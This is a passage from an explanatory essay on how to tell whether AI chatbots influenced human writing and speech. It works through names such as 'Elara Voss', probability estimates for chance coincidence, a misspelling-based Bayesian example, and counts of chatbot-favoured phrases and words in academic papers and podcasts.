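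Read's search for earlier human uses of the name is harder to assess, because he mentions public records and books but gives few details of how he searched them. He also says the two words had never appeared next to each other, even by accident, which no search could establish. Players of online games and writers of fan fiction have invented enormous numbers of characters, often on forums that search engines don't cover, and a single earlier Elara Voss would mean that a person used the name first.

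People used both halves of the name "Elara Voss" before AI models did. *World of Warcraft* has a character called Lilian Voss, and *Star Wars: The Old Republic* has Elara Dorne. Fans have written a lot about both games online. If no person had combined the two halves, the first model to do so originated the full name, though from familiar parts. Later models may have learned it from stories written by earlier ones.

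The 62 books are weaker evidence of influence than they seem, because if a model wrote a book and somebody published it unread, no person took up the name. A writer choosing the name for her own character would be clearer evidence. In the forum thread *Beneath the Exhibition and "Elara Voss"*, players of text-based games discussed a game that used the name. One thought the author might have included it as a joke about AI stories. AI might also have helped with brainstorming. In either case the author would have got the name from AI output, directly or through other people. The game would count against influence only if the author had thought of the name independently, which nobody in the discussion could rule out.

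A similar name reached a wider public in 2026. 404 Media reports that web searches for "Elias Thorne", who is often a lighthouse keeper in chatbots' stories, rose sharply early that year. In May, Sil Hamilton and David Mimno of Cornell University published a study of 20,000 stories written by chatbots from four companies or institutes. They used only five prompts and found that the same 11 words kept recurring, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara. The searches show that people had come across Elias Thorne and wanted to know more, but not that they had started using the name themselves.

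First names alone are much harder to trace. According to Vice, the website Namerology made Elara its name of the year for 2025 because AI uses it so often. But the name comes from Greek mythology, so parents who choose it may not have got it from a chatbot.

### Why a strange name is easier to trace than a belief

An exact search can find "Elara Voss" in any text that spells it correctly, and two people are unlikely to invent it by chance. Suppose writers have named 10 million characters in English, calling one in 50,000 Elara and giving one in 20,000 the surname Voss. If they chose the two names independently, the expected number of characters called Elara Voss would be 10,000,000 / (50,000 × 20,000), or 0.01. If writers who chose one of the names were ten times as likely to choose the other, the expected number would still be only 0.1.

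"Marcus Chen", a name chatbots often give to software developers, is more likely to arise by chance. If one character in 1,000 is called Marcus and one in 1,000 is called Chen, the same calculation gives ten characters called Marcus Chen without AI. All these rates are invented, but they show why a natural combination is poor evidence of a connection.

Several names together can be stronger evidence than one name. *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* describes a study called "The Ghost Couple", which found that models tend to produce certain names in sets. Gemini, for example, often produces Aris Thorne and Lena Petrova. A web page with both names is more likely to come from a model than a page with only one, because a person who invented the first name would have no particular reason to add the second.

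The same model may coin even a very rare name many times. If a chatbot calls its heroine Elara Voss in one story out of 1,000, and users request a million stories, about 1,000 users will receive the name separately. Two of them may then publish novels about her without having copied each other or seen the first such story in the provider's log. The model would have influenced both writers, though not through its earliest use of the name. A claim about influence should therefore name the model unless there is evidence that people got the idea from one particular answer.

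Beliefs are harder to trace because people can restate them in any words or hold them without writing them down. An accidental detail can help, for example if the Velmouth chatbot's answer of November 2023 misspelled the harbourmaster's name and the magazine article of 2025 misspelled it the same way.

Before noticing the shared misspelling, a reader might think there was a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the writer had used the chatbot's answer. If a writer who used it would repeat the misspelling half the time, and any other writer would make it once in 200 articles, the misspelling is 100 times as likely to come from a writer who used the answer. That raises the odds to 25 to 1, or about 96%. But if the undated forum post has the misspelling too, the chatbot and the magazine may both have taken it from there, and the calculation no longer applies. The writer's notes or chat history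 would be much better evidence than the misspelling.

### Counting favourite words

Counting words that chatbots use unusually often can support a claim that chatbots influenced people's language, but never a claim that chatbots used the words first, because the words are old; people were using "delve" centuries before computers existed.

Longer phrases can show very large changes. Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘AI slop’ in education research ‘or lose teacher trust’* reports counts by Vainker, a critic of undeclared AI use in education research.

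| Phrase in academic papers | Uses before 2023 | Uses since 2023 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This approach allows for a more nuanced understanding of" | 54 | 791 | 15 times |
| "underscoring the need for a nuanced" | 17 | 583 | 34 times |
| "tailored to diverse cultural contexts" | 6 | 94 | 16 times |

If all 54 early uses of the first phrase fell within a period as short as the one since 2023, and the rate would otherwise have stayed the same, then about 737 of the 791 later uses (93%) are beyond what that rate would produce. The early uses were presumably spread over a longer time, so the yearly rate would have risen even more. But academics publish more papers each year, and picking phrases because they look suspicious tends to turn up large increases. Counting ordinary phrases of similar length in the same papers would show how much of the rise is unusual.

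Single words appear in more papers but are less distinctive. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* reports that a researcher named Gray searched a database of more than 140 million papers for words such as "intricate", "meticulous" and "commendable". He estimated that chatbots had left traces in at least 60,000 papers, slightly more than 1% of those published in 2023. Many people already used words like "meticulous" before 2023, so the estimate depends on how often they would have used them that year without chatbots.

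Both counts measure what appears in papers, which may not be what their authors have learned to say. An author may write a paper in her own words and then have a chatbot improve the English. Times Higher Education raised this possibility with Vainker, who had said that most of the suspected papers came from authors in China. These authors might never use the phrase "a more nuanced understanding" without a chatbot's help.

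Speech is better evidence that people themselves have changed, because a chatbot can't easily edit a live conversation. The study of "delve" described in the first section used podcasts and academic talks. Academics may read their talks from scripts a chatbot has polished, so an increase in unscripted podcasts would be more convincing than one in talks alone. A sudden change soon after the release would also be better evidence than a gradual rise that began earlier.

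Even then, a speaker may have picked up "delve" from a colleague who never uses a chatbot, or from a newspaper article about how often chatbots use it. The colleague may have used the word since childhood, or may have got it indirectly from a chatbot, which would still count as influence. If a word's rate rises from 10 to 15 uses per million and ChatGPT caused the whole increase, two-thirds of the later uses would have occurred anyway, and no one could tell from a recording which ones they were.
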